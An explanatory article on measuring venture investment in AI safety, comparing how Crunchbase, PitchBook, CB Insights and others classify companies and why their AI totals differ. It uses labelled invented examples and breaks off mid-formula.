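# How to measure investment in AI safety when venture databases have no category for it

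## What counts as investment in AI safety

Investment in AI safety is money that investors put into companies in return for shares and that pays for work to stop AI systems from causing harm. Much of this money would come from venture capital, which is investment in young private companies. Three commercial databases that track venture capital, Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights, regularly publish standard totals for artificial intelligence but none for AI safety. An analyst who wants a safety total therefore has to work out what part of the AI money pays for safety.

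AI venture totals are so large that a small error in deciding what counts as safety can change the estimate by billions of dollars. PitchBook's *Venture Monitor* for the second quarter (2026) puts AI deal value (the money in all the funding rounds it counts) at $355.9 billion for US companies in the first half of 2026, or 86% of all US venture money. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) gives worldwide totals of $237.6 billion for the first quarter and $149.5 billion for the second. Crunchbase's worldwide figure for the third quarter is $102 billion, out of $159 billion in all venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). One percent of even the smallest of these AI totals is about $1 billion.

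### What a database records about a round

A venture database records private companies, their investors and the deals between them. Its basic unit is the funding round, in which a company sells shares to investors.

Fennel Systems, an invented company, sells software that tests banks' chatbots for false or harmful answers. In March 2026 it sells $10 million of new shares to two venture firms, valuing the company at $50 million after the sale (its "post-money valuation"). A venture database records the company's name, the date, the amount, the valuation, the two investors and the type of round (a Series A, usually the first large round after the initial "seed" money).

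Software libraries that read Crunchbase's data give a good idea of the fields it has for a funding round. RubyDoc.info's *Crunchbase::Models::FundingRound* lists the dates on which the company announced and closed the round, its stage and type, the money raised and the target. pycrunchbase, a library for an older version of Crunchbase's interface, also lists the series and links to the investors, the company and the news coverage. None of pycrunchbase's sixteen properties and three kinds of link describes what the money will pay for.

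Funding announcements give much the same facts. For the AI infrastructure company Modal Labs, *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026) gives the size of the round ($750 million), the series (D), the post-money valuation ($15.75 billion) and the investors, led by Accel. To learn that Fennel's $10 million has anything to do with safety, an analyst has to look beyond the details of the round to the company's profile, which includes a description and the categories the database has assigned.

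Measuring the size of a round also takes care. PitchBook counts equity (shares) bought by outside investors and leaves pure loans out of deal value. It includes deals that mix shares and loans in both its deal figures and its separate venture debt figures, so adding the two counts those deals twice. PitchBook also notes that investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round earlier, so the headline figure overstated the new money. CB Insights divides the same total into three Anthropic rounds in that quarter, of $50 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion, and the two smaller ones are presumably the earlier commitments. Either treatment is defensible, but an analyst who merges the two databases without noticing the difference will count $15 billion twice.

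### Four kinds of safety work

People use "AI safety" for at least four kinds of work, and different companies do them.

Frontier safety research is work to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes alignment (making a system behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey last updated in January 2025, uses roughly this definition and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. One of its examples is Conjecture, a company founded in 2022 that had raised $25 million in venture capital.

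Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is much harder to classify. It raised $2 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, and Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. The company has never sold anything, as Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit 5 Md$ dans Safe Superintelligence* notes, and it plans to release no products before it builds a safe superintelligence, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Its stated aim would make all of this money investment in AI safety, but that is a weak test, since most of the leading AI companies also want their systems to be safe. The money also supports work on capabilities. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026) reports that the Nvidia deal will help the company increase its computing power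 about tenfold, and a company needs computing power on that scale to build a more capable system. A better test is how much of the company's research is about safety, but outsiders can't apply it because the company keeps its research secret.

AI assurance covers products and services that test, monitor, audit or govern AI systems for the organisations that use them. Fennel is a clear example. A borderline case would be a general monitoring tool that mainly tracks the speed, cost and errors of a firm's AI systems but also flags harmful answers. The terms in this area are unsettled. The OECD policy brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* proposes studying how investors judge "trustworthy AI" and whether they need standard terms for it.

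AI security is the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that the investment firm DataTribe classed more than one in three US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026 as AI security. Most of these companies are building ways to secure AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. DataTribe has a separate category, "AI SecOps", for startups whose AI runs security operations on its own. These startups mostly fall outside the definition above, because the systems they protect may not involve AI, such as an ordinary payroll server. The label "AI security" is not enough to tell the two kinds of company apart. Whiting, for example, calls Upwind Security and Armadin "AI security heavyweights", which could describe either kind.

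Physical safety means preventing robots, vehicles and other machines from causing injury or damage. A company that makes sensors to stop a robot arm when a worker reaches into its path clearly belongs in this category. Waymo, the self-driving car company, is borderline. Avoiding collisions is a large part of what its software has to do, and it could hardly sell rides otherwise. But its investors are funding a transport business, which has raised $27.1 billion by PitchBook's count. According to *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026), Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic together took 83% of the $189 billion that startups raised worldwide in February 2026. Counting all of Waymo's funding as physical safety would produce a total that mostly measures investment in self-driving cars.

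The table shows what the choice of definition does to an invented quarter with four rounds, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Frontier safety research only | With assurance and AI security | With physical safety too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability laboratory | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fennel Systems | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Security for AI agents | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Robot safety sensors | 0 | 0 | 15 |
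| Total | 25 | 75 | 90 |

The widest definition gives more than three times the money of the narrowest. Adding one round the size of Safe Superintelligence's, and counting all of it as frontier safety research, brings the totals to $5,025 million, $5,075 million and $5,090 million, so the choice of definition hardly matters. Because one borderline decision can affect the total far more than the definition does, an analyst should state the definition, name the largest doubtful companies, and give the total with and without them.

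### Investment, grants, spending and purchases

Money reaches safety work in several ways, and a venture database covers only one of them.

An investor buys shares in the hope of selling them later at a profit, while a grant-maker pays for research or training it wants done and gets no shares. The same organisation can receive both kinds of funding. Conjecture has raised $25 million of venture capital, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also lists a $245,000 grant to it in 2023 from the foundation Open Philanthropy, for a research training programme.

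A company's own spending is what it pays for safety staff, computing and equipment, whatever the source of the money. A large firm can fund this work from its profits, in which case there is no funding round for a database to record. For AI as a whole, this unrecorded spending is large. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times that year's worldwide venture investment in AI.

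Customers' purchases are different again. If a bank pays Fennel $300,000 to audit its chatbot, the fee is revenue for Fennel, and the bank owns no part of the company afterwards. Purchases can grow quickly without leaving a trace in venture data. In September 2026, during a public uproar over AI safety, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, found that the founders they interviewed thought of the matter as a cybersecurity problem. Modal's co-founder Erik Bernhardsson told them that his company was using frontier models in partial replacement of expensive outside security consultants. Whatever Modal pays for those models is a purchase. (Whether it is a purchase of AI safety depends on the definition, as with AI SecOps.)

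Adding all of these into one total often counts the same dollars more than once as they change hands. Suppose Fennel raises its $10 million and spends all of it on safety engineers over the next two years. An analyst who adds the investment to the spending reports $20 million, though only $10 million existed. Suppose banks also pay Fennel $2 million in audit fees, and Fennel spends that on engineers too. Fennel has now received $12 million and spent $12 million, and adding the two gives $24 million. If the analyst also adds what the banks spend on AI safety, the $2 million is counted a third time and the total reaches $26 million.

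The way to avoid counting money twice is to measure it at one point, either when it comes into the organisations doing the work (as investment, grants or fees) or when those organisations pay it out. Even then, incoming money can be counted twice if it passes through two funders. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, because the total already includes the grants that fund makes with the money.

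The amounts companies raise and spend also won't match year by year, because companies raise large sums at once and spend them slowly, often mostly on things other than safety. The same survey reports that Anthropic had raised over $7 billion in venture capital and estimates that its safety team cost between $6.2 million and $32 million a year. Both figures are long out of date, but they show how poorly a company's funding can indicate its safety budget.

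### The basic identity

For investment proper, every estimate comes down to one formula:

S = Σ (Rᵢ × sᵢ)

S is total safety investment in the period, Rᵢ is the size of round i, and sᵢ is that round's safety share, the fraction assigned to safety, from 0 to 1. The sum includes all rounds in the period.

Suppose three companies raise money in a quarter. Fennel raises $10 million and does only safety work, so its share is 1 and it contributes $10 million. A robot maker raises $200 million and devotes 5% of it to safety, which adds another $10 million. A photo-editing company raises $50 million and does no safety work, so its share is 0. Safety investment is then $20 million out of $260 million, or 7.7%, and half of it comes from the robot maker, which would not appear on a list of safety companies.

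The share depends on the definition. Fennel's share is 1 if assurance counts and 0 if only frontier safety research does. An analyst who wants separate totals for the four kinds of work needs four shares for each round, and they must not add up to more than 1. If Fennel's software also tests whether attackers can manipulate a chatbot, its $10 million has to be divided between assurance and AI security, because entering the full amount under both would count it twice.

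The formula multiplies the size of a round by its safety share, so an error in the share matters most for the largest rounds. Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion counts for 4.9% of Crunchbase's AI total for the third quarter of 2026 if its share is 1, but only 1.0% if its share is 0.2. For Anthropic's $65 billion round, each percentage point of safety share adds $650 million, which is 26 times the venture capital in the survey's figure for Conjecture. A rough guess about Anthropic's share could therefore easily affect the total more than a perfect list of small specialist companies.

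Methods of estimating S differ in how they find rounds and how they set the share. The simplest is to list safety companies, assign a share of 1 to each of their rounds, and assign 0 to all other rounds. Other methods include mixed companies and estimate a fraction for each, which captures the robot maker's $10 million but requires information that isn't in the funding record.

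## How Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights classify companies

Funding records have no field for what the money will be spent on, so an analyst looking for investment in AI safety has to start from the categories that the database gives each company. How useful these categories are depends on who assigns them, what evidence they use, whether a company can belong to several, and whether users can search by them. All three databases use more than one set of categories. PitchBook has at least four, and a company can be in a category in one set but not in a category with nearly the same name in another.

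### PitchBook's four systems

PitchBook collects information from news articles, press releases, regulatory filings and company websites, and its staff also contact companies, investors and lawyers. It then sorts companies in four ways.

| System | How a company gets in | Several per company? | Search filter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | PitchBook assigns one to every company | One primary industry | Yes |
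| Standard vertical | Keyword-based tagging | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst-curated vertical | An analyst picks it, by primary focus only | Normally one | No |
| Emerging Space | Keywords that PitchBook chooses for a new market | Yes | Yes |

PitchBook gives every company a primary industry, such as healthcare or information technology, while its verticals can cut across industries, according to a guide by Brown University Library. PitchBook's *What are industry verticals?* gives two startups as examples. SoFi is an online bank, so its industry is consumer finance, and Kin sells insurance online, so its industry is property and casualty insurance, but both belong to the financial technology (fintech) vertical. Safety companies also fall under different industries. Fennel's would probably be business software, and the maker of robot safety sensors would come under some kind of industrial equipment,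 so only a vertical could group them. PitchBook has more than fifty standard verticals, including artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML), cybersecurity and autonomous cars, but none for AI safety.

Users can also search by two outside coding systems, GECS and SIC. PitchBook's *How to search using industries, verticals, and keywords* recommends SIC codes for work with regulatory filings and older databases, and GECS codes for finer, more modern industry categories. Both describe a company's line of business, so they have the same weakness as PitchBook's own industries. Keywords are more promising because they can be as narrow as needed. PitchBook takes some from the company's description and its analysts add others. Brown University Library compares them to hashtags. However, a keyword search finds only companies that someone has described in those words.

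A company can have several standard verticals, so the verticals' totals overlap heavily. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), from PitchBook and America's National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), gives the market value of companies in ten verticals. The largest are software as a service ($3.6 trillion), AI/ML ($3.3 trillion) and "Big Data" ($1.6 trillion), and all ten add up to $14 trillion. But NVCA (2026) puts the combined value of all 859 active American unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) at $4.34 trillion. Smaller companies are very unlikely to account for the other $9.7 trillion, which means much of the total must be counted under two or more verticals.

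PitchBook's analyst-curated verticals are much stricter than its standard ones. PitchBook gives the example of Huel, which makes nutritional meal supplements and sells them online. Huel has three standard verticals: e-commerce, foodtech, and "LOHAS & Wellness" (lifestyles of health and sustainability). Among the curated verticals, it appears under foodtech but not e-commerce, because selling online is not its main business. According to PitchBook's *Understanding Analyst-Curated Verticals*, there are thirty curated verticals, and PitchBook updates the set at least once a year. The closest to AI safety are "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and "Information Security". Users can't filter searches by curated vertical, but they can save a vertical's list of companies and use it in later searches.

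Even if PitchBook created a curated vertical for AI safety, the primary-focus rule would limit which companies qualified. Fennel would qualify, but the robot maker from the earlier example would not, because its safety share is 5%.

The fourth system, Emerging Spaces, covers new markets and technologies that have recently started to attract attention. PitchBook tracks more than 85 of them, and its examples include ghost kitchens (restaurants that only deliver) and clean meat. Ideas for new ones come mainly from its technology analysts, but also from its data team, from software that looks for unusual keywords in the news, and from sales staff. PitchBook's *Emerging Spaces tool and methodology* sets four conditions for entry:

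- The space has more than five companies and generally fewer than 200.
- At least ten relevant news articles appeared in the last six months.
- PitchBook judges that the space is likely to become more prominent.
- At least 20% of the companies have recorded deals.

Suppose PitchBook's analysts find forty companies that test or audit AI systems, and eight of them have raised money. That is exactly 20%, so AI assurance could qualify if it also had enough news coverage and a favourable judgment about its growth. Now suppose only five companies do alignment research, and each has raised $5 billion. Alignment research would have too few companies to qualify, and the amount of money a space attracts is not a criterion. These thresholds could easily exclude frontier safety research, which has few companies, some of them very large.

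If a relevant space exists on a given date (PitchBook offers the full list of spaces as a download), it is a good starting point, because users can filter by it and see which keywords PitchBook used to build it. It would still be a poor basis for a total, because PitchBook describes the company lists as representative, not exhaustive, and a space that passes 200 companies may become a vertical, remain a space or disappear from the system. An analyst who wants figures for several years should save the list of companies each time.

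### The four segments of PitchBook's AI vertical

PitchBook's regular reports on AI investment use the curated AI vertical, which has four segments. *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Overview* (Burke, 2024) defines the segments, and *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends* (Zabelin, 2025) gives the deal value of each for the twelve months to September 2025.

| Segment | What it contains | Deal value ($ billion) | Deals |
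| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal platforms | General tools for building and using AI in any industry | 128.5 | 1,472 |
| Vertical applications | AI products for one industry or business function | 74.5 | 3,443 |
| Autonomous machines | Self-driving vehicles and intelligent robots | 23.0 | 355 |
| Semiconductors | AI chips, related devices and rented computing power | 16.0 | 280 |

Horizontal platforms take in five subsegments:

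- **AI core** covers the building blocks of AI systems, such as developer tools, data preparation and automated machine learning.
- **Computer vision** covers the analysis of images and video, including facial recognition and the labelling of visual data.
- **Foundation models** covers companies that train large general-purpose models, often with human-level general AI as a long-term goal.
- **Natural language technology** covers conversational AI, translation and the analysis of text.
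- **AI automation platforms** covers software that automates business processes, including business intelligence, contract management and the running of IT systems.

None of these is a category for safety, testing or governance. Vertical applications have six subsegments (financial services, healthcare, consumer, industrial, IT and transportation), and the closest match is "information security automation", which is part of IT. The vertical can also include companies that don't use AI, since Burke notes that some horizontal platforms help to improve AI systems without using it themselves. A safety company that audits chatbots by hand could therefore still be in the data.

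PitchBook seems to assign each deal to a single segment. For the third quarter of 2025, the four segments add up exactly to the published total of 1,086 deals and $54.8 billion. For the twelve months, they exceed the total by 38 deals and $1.7 billion, so a few deals may have changed segment or been entered twice. Using one segment per deal prevents double counting, but a company that does two things shows up under only one of them.

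The scheme also changes over time. In 2024 Burke added a category for companies that rent out graphics processors and put it in the semiconductor segment. In May 2026 PitchBook added a more detailed taxonomy of 209 categories. The four segments were still in use for the first quarter of that year, when horizontal platforms received $197 billion in 396 deals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. That was 77% of all AI deal value, up from 45% in 2025, so knowing only that a round belongs to "horizontal platforms" narrows the search very little.

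### Crunchbase's industries and micro-industries

Crunchbase's older system has two levels, with specific industries inside broader industry groups. *Startup DB*, a startup database run by the innovation software company Qmarkets, appears to use the same scheme. Its "Administrative Services" group, for example, contains call centres, courier services and debt collection. A company on Crunchbase can have several industries, and users can filter by them. Companies can edit their own profiles, so a label may partly reflect how a founder wants the business to look. Fennel might choose artificial intelligence, compliance and banking, and its $10 million would then count in full towards each.

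In June 2026 Crunchbase added a much finer layer of more than 5,100 "micro-industries", which group companies by what they build. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Crunchbase starts with 2.7 million private companies and their 13.2 million products. A clustering program groups similar products, then a large language model improves the group names, tidies the hierarchy and assigns companies to groups. A company can be in several micro-industries at once. Customers on the Business plan can search by micro-industry, and the classifications are also available through one of Crunchbase's data interfaces.

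Crunchbase's main example is self-driving technology. The standard North American industry codes would put every autonomous vehicle company into one broad class, whereas the new system separates robotaxi and shuttle services, for example, from mobile robots and from self-driving vehicle systems. The other examples in PPC Land's account come from logistics software. None is about AI safety, assurance or governance, but a handful of examples out of 5,100 doesn't show that such a category is missing. The public account of the launch does not include the full list. A customer with access to the search could check in a few minutes, and until somebody has, it would be wrong to write that Crunchbase "has no category for AI safety" without saying which of its two systems is meant.

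Micro-industries are likely to be better at finding AI assurance and AI security companies than frontier safety research, because the system is built from products. If enough companies sell similar software for testing chatbots, a clustering program should group them. For a research laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, the program has very little product information to use, so the laboratory's classification must depend on whatever its description happens to say.

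Micro-industries also make investment harder to total because they can overlap and their membership changes. If Fennel belongs to both a micro-industry for AI testing and one for banking compliance, adding the two totals counts its $10 million twice, so the analyst has to merge the lists of companies and remove duplicates before adding up funding rounds. Crunchbase also keeps regrouping companies as its data change, so a micro-industry's total for 2025 can rise or fall in 2027 without any new deals.

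It is unclear how accurate the assignments are. Crunchbase reported that human reviewers found 88.7% of entries correct overall in the competitor lists it launched on the same day. Those lists are also produced by combining machine learning with a language model, so the result is encouraging about the general approach, but it doesn't measure whether companies are in the right micro-industry.

### CB Insights and Dealroom

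CB Insights classifies companies in tiers, by sector, then industry, then sub-industry. Its analysts also group companies into collections by theme, such as AI, and a company can be in more than one collection. The tiers work much like PitchBook's industries, and the collections like its curated verticals, though only PitchBook has the rule about primary focus.

CB Insights also groups companies into "markets", which are narrower still. Its *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) ranks markets by a score for hiring momentum and links to an index that users can sort by the companies' average quality score and filter by the number of deals in the past year. The hiring ranking leaves out any market with fewer than five scored companies. As with Emerging Spaces, such a minimum makes frontier safety research less likely to appear, so a market's absence from a published ranking is weak evidence that CB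 Insights has no such market. The company's AI 100, a yearly selection of promising private AI companies, can show that a kind of company exists but not how much money that kind has raised, because it includes only a hundred hand-picked companies.

Dealroom, a European competitor, does have a category close to AI safety, called "explainable and responsible AI", which gives an analyst a list to start from. But the name fits only part of what people mean by AI safety. Software that explains to a bank why its model turned down a loan would clearly qualify. A tool that checks the model for racial bias might too, though the survey of AI safety funding described earlier excludes fairness. A company that protects AI agents from attackers might not qualify, and it's hard to guess whether an alignment laboratory would. The money in this category therefore gives a rough figure for investment in some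 of AI assurance.

### Why the AI totals for 2025 differ

AI itself has a category in all of these databases, and their totals still disagree.

| Source | AI total for 2025 ($ billion) | How it selects AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crunchbase | about 211 | Its own industry categories |
| PitchBook, AI reports | 243.9, later 254.4 | Analyst-curated vertical |
| OECD | 258.7 | Preqin's categories and a keyword search |
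| PitchBook and NVCA | about 270 | Probably the standard vertical |

The $243.9 billion comes from PitchBook's *Access AI/ML Investment Landscape*. The last figure, $270 billion, is calculated from an early analysis by PitchBook and NVCA, reported in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, which put all venture deals at $512 billion and AI's share at 52.7%. It is $26 billion higher than the $243.9 billion for the same year, most likely because the two figures use different definitions of AI. PitchBook's AI reports use the curated vertical, with its rule about primary focus. The *Venture Monitor*, which PitchBook produces with NVCA, sorts market value by headings such as "Big Data" and "Mobile" that exist only among the standard verticals, so it probably also uses the looser, keyword-based version of AI. If so, roughly $26 billion went to companies with an AI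 tag but a different main business.

The OECD uses data from Preqin, a British company, and counts a firm as AI if Preqin's categories mark it as such or if the OECD's software finds the right keywords in its description. The method note, *Preqin data*, calls these "AI and data firms" and adds that the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes the data. The OECD's total for AI investment in 2025 is only 6% above PitchBook's $243.9 billion, but this is partly luck, because its total for all venture capital is much lower, at $427.1 billion compared with PitchBook's $512 billion. AI therefore makes up 61% of the money in the OECD's data and about half in PitchBook's. The AI totals for 2021 are much further apart, at $257.3 billion in the OECD's data and $166.2 billion in PitchBook's latest figure.

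Sources can define the same category differently. The OECD counts $35.3 billion for generative AI firms in 2025. PitchBook records a single round of $40 billion for OpenAI in the same year, so the OECD must have either put at least part of OpenAI's money in another category or recorded a smaller round. PitchBook also includes autonomous vehicles in its AI vertical, while the OECD attributes China's flat AI share partly to growth in "non-AI-related" investment in areas that include autonomous vehicles. For an analyst whose definition of AI safety covers physical safety, the choice of source therefore determines whether the AI total includes some of the most relevant companies.

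Much of the $33 billion gap between PitchBook's and Crunchbase's totals could come from differences in which deals they include and at what size. According to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses PitchBook's data, four deals made up 30% of the 2025 total, and the other 7,172 came to $170 billion. OpenAI's round alone is larger than the gap. If one database records a round in full when the company announces it and the other records each instalment when it arrives, a single deal could produce most of the difference. The published totals are not detailed enough to show whether this happened.

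Totals also depend on when they were published, because databases revise their figures for past years. By its report on the first quarter of 2026, PitchBook had raised its AI total for 2025 from $243.9 billion to $254.4 billion. Some revisions happen because deals are discovered late, and the OECD warns that Preqin often adds deals, particularly small ones, after the fact. But between Burke's report of April 2024 and Zabelin's of November 2025, PitchBook raised its AI deal value for every year from 2018 to 2023 and lowered its deal count for each. For 2021, value rose from $143.0 billion to $166.2 billion while the count fell from 9,645 to 9,607. Late additions alone would have raised both, so PitchBook must also have removed deals, perhaps because its analysts changed their minds about which companies belong in the vertical.

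Figures for recent months are the least settled. In November 2025 PitchBook counted 3,910 AI deals for the first nine months of the year, but its full-year count was 7,176. The fourth quarter can hardly have supplied all 3,266 extra deals, since none of the five quarters in Zabelin's summary had more than 1,645. PitchBook had evidently added many deals to earlier quarters or widened its list of companies. The revisions changed the dollar total less. PitchBook's original $176.5 billion plus the $54 billion it gives for the fourth quarter makes $230.5 billion, which is about $13 billion short of its full-year total, and revisions account for the difference. Late additions are a particular problem for safety estimates, because most specialist safety companies raise small rounds, which databases tend to find late.

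Revisions can also go down. The first reported total for all U.S. venture capital in 2025 was $339.4 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *2025 U.S. VC deal value soared to $339.4 billion, says PitchBook*), and NVCA's yearbook later gave $320 billion. PitchBook now seems to use the lower figure. In July, SiliconANGLE described the new half-year total of $412.7 billion as nearly 30% above all of 2025 (*US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate*, 2026). That total is 29% above $320 billion but only 22% above $339.4 billion.

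Bain & Company presumably uses a narrower definition of AI than any in the table, counting far fewer companies. Its *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at a little over a quarter of worldwide venture funding for the full year 2025. CB Insights put it at 51% for the first nine months, according to Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025). A quarter of PitchBook's $512 billion would be $128 billion, about half of PitchBook's own AI total.

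These disagreements are a minor problem for a safety estimate. Suppose safety investment in 2025 was $1 billion. That would be 0.47% of Crunchbase's AI total, 0.41% of PitchBook's $243.9 billion and 0.39% of the OECD's, so "about 0.4%" would be close enough with any of the three. The choice of what counts as safety is a much larger source of error, and it more than tripled the total in the invented quarter earlier. The disagreements do rule out estimating safety investment by subtracting one database's figures for clearly unrelated categories from another's AI total, because a gap of $33 billion between two databases is far larger than any plausible answer.

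### AI totals for 2026

The table gives the most recent figures in billions of dollars. All are subject to the same kinds of revision.

| Period in 2026 | Area | Source of data | AI | All venture capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | World | PitchBook | 255.5 | – |
| First quarter | World | Crunchbase | 242 | about 300 |
| First quarter | World | CB Insights | 237.6 | – |
| Second quarter | World | CB Insights | 149.5 | – |
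| Third quarter | World | Crunchbase | 102 | 159 |
| First half | United States | PitchBook | 355.9 | 412.7 |
| First three quarters | United States | Probably PitchBook | about 427 | 515.8 |

Crunchbase's first-quarter figures come secondhand from Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026). The three databases are $18 billion apart for that quarter, more than three times the size of Safe Superintelligence's latest round. The last row comes from Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026), which gives AI's share as 82.7%. That row is consistent with PitchBook's half-year figures, and together they imply about $71 billion of American AI investment in the third quarter.

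Crunchbase's worldwide AI total for the first three quarters of the year must be at least about $478 billion. Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, reports a half-year total consistent with Crunchbase's quarterly figures. Subtracting the first quarter's $300 billion leaves $210 billion for the second. International Business Times reports that AI's share of Crunchbase's total was 64% in the third quarter and higher in both earlier quarters. AI therefore raised at least $134 billion in the second quarter, in addition to $242 billion in the first and $102 billion in the third.

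Estimates of total venture capital vary by a similar amount. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion worldwide in the third quarter. That is 7% more than Crunchbase's figure. For the first three quarters, Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698.3 billion, while adding Riley's half-year figure to Crunchbase's third-quarter figure gives about $669 billion.

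The best current denominator for a worldwide list of safety companies is Crunchbase's $102 billion for the third quarter, or roughly $480 billion for the year so far. For an American list, it is the $427 billion. The denominator has to cover the same area and period as the safety rounds. If an analyst finds $600 million of safety rounds worldwide in the first three quarters, including $400 million for American companies, the safety share is about 0.13% worldwide and 0.09% in the United States. Dividing the worldwide $600 million by the American $427 billion gives 0.14%, which looks plausible but overstates the American share by half.

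## Why safety companies are counted as platforms, automation or security

Venture money for specialist safety companies does appear in the databases' totals, but usually under another label. Fiddler AI sells software that monitors AI agents and explains their decisions, so it is an AI assurance company by the definitions above. In May 2026, *The SaaS-Pocalypse Opportunity* (Torrijos and George, 2026), by two PitchBook analysts, listed it under both risk management and model operations. In November, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) described it as an AI security company, and *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) called it a cybersecurity startup. None of these labels is wrong. A company's label depends mostly on what it sells, how it describes itself and who owns it, and very little on the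 purpose of its work.

### Categories follow products and buyers

Investors use databases to find competing companies, so the categories group companies that sell similar products to similar buyers. Safety is a purpose, and companies that share it can sell very different products. Even a single product can fit several markets. If engineers buy Fennel's chatbot tests to check each new version before release, Fennel competes with other developer tools. If a bank's security team buys the same tests to see whether attackers can manipulate the chatbot, Fennel competes with security products. If the compliance department buys them, Fennel competes with governance companies.

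In the AI taxonomy that PitchBook added in May 2026, Torrijos and George divide the AI economy into 209 categories, which they call "deployments", and give each one a description and a list of about ten market leaders. Many of the categories cover things far removed from AI software, such as hard disks, mobile phone masts and diesel generators, which each have their own. Safety work appears in at least ten categories, spread over five of the taxonomy's larger groups.

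| Category | Group | Safety-related work | Some named leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI trust, risk & security management | Governance | Red-teaming, logging, preventing bias | Credo AI, Fiddler AI, Lakera, WhyLabs |
| Digital labor workforce management | Governance | Checking agents for false output and drift | AgentOps, Arize AI, WhyLabs |
| Agentic evaluation & simulation | Agentic AI | Testing agents before release | Patronus AI, Giskard, WhyLabs |
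| HITL exception routing | Agentic AI | Passing an agent's failures to a human | Scale AI, Labelbox |
| AI training data & RLHF | Generative AI | Human feedback to align models | Scale AI, Snorkel AI |
| MLOps model management | Generative AI | Monitoring models in use | Fiddler AI, Arthur AI, WhyLabs |
| GenAI orchestration & LLMOps | Generative AI | Guardrails on inputs and outputs | Portkey, Galileo, WhyLabs |
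| Deepfake detection & cryptographic provenance | Secure delivery | Checking where media came from | Truepic, Reality Defender |
| Machine identity & digital labor IAM | Secure delivery | Controlling what agents can access | Aembit, Okta |
| Robotic teleoperation & fleet management | Physical AI | Human control when a robot's AI fails | Formant, Fernride |

The first row is the closest to a category for AI safety. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The companies in this row mostly do AI assurance, with some AI security. Testing an agent before release and monitoring a model afterwards fall under two other categories. PitchBook separates the three by type of product rather than by buyer, since all three descriptions mention customers' compliance spending.

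Human feedback is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. A developer can use this to make a model refuse dangerous requests or write better advertisements. PitchBook's category covers both uses, along with ordinary data labelling, so even a complete list of its companies would be little help in estimating how much of their work is for safety.

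None of PitchBook's 209 categories is for alignment research, interpretability or tests for dangerous abilities. The word "alignment" appears in only one category description, for team communication tools such as Slack. A safety laboratory that trains large models would probably go under "foundational language models", where PitchBook puts Anthropic. The category for Goodfire, an interpretability startup that raised $150 million in February 2026 according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), is less clear. PitchBook doesn't name it as a leader in any category. Physical safety has no category either. A maker of robot safety sensors might go under "sensors, discretes & passives", which also includes companies that make capacitors.

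PitchBook's May 2026 "AI technology investment taxonomy" also doesn't break down venture capital. The $5.4 trillion figure attached to it is what businesses and the largest cloud companies spend on technology, and is about 21 times PitchBook's total for AI venture investment in 2025. Many of the companies the taxonomy names as leaders, such as Microsoft, are listed and don't raise venture capital. The taxonomy has a category for AI trust, risk and security management but none for alignment or interpretability. Torrijos and George give no dollar figure for any single category, so the taxonomy provides no venture total for safety.

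### Counting one company five times

Adding up the funding rounds of the companies in each relevant category does not give a reliable total for AI safety, because it can count the same round more than once. PitchBook designed its categories so that each product belongs to only one, but a company can belong to several if its products do.

WhyLabs, a Seattle startup that sold software for monitoring AI applications, appears as a market leader in five of the categories in the table above. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* reports that it raised a $10 million Series A in 2021. Each of the five categories would include that round in full, so adding them together would count it as $50 million.

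In general, if company i raised Rᵢ and belongs to nᵢ categories, adding up the categories gives

Σ (nᵢ × Rᵢ)

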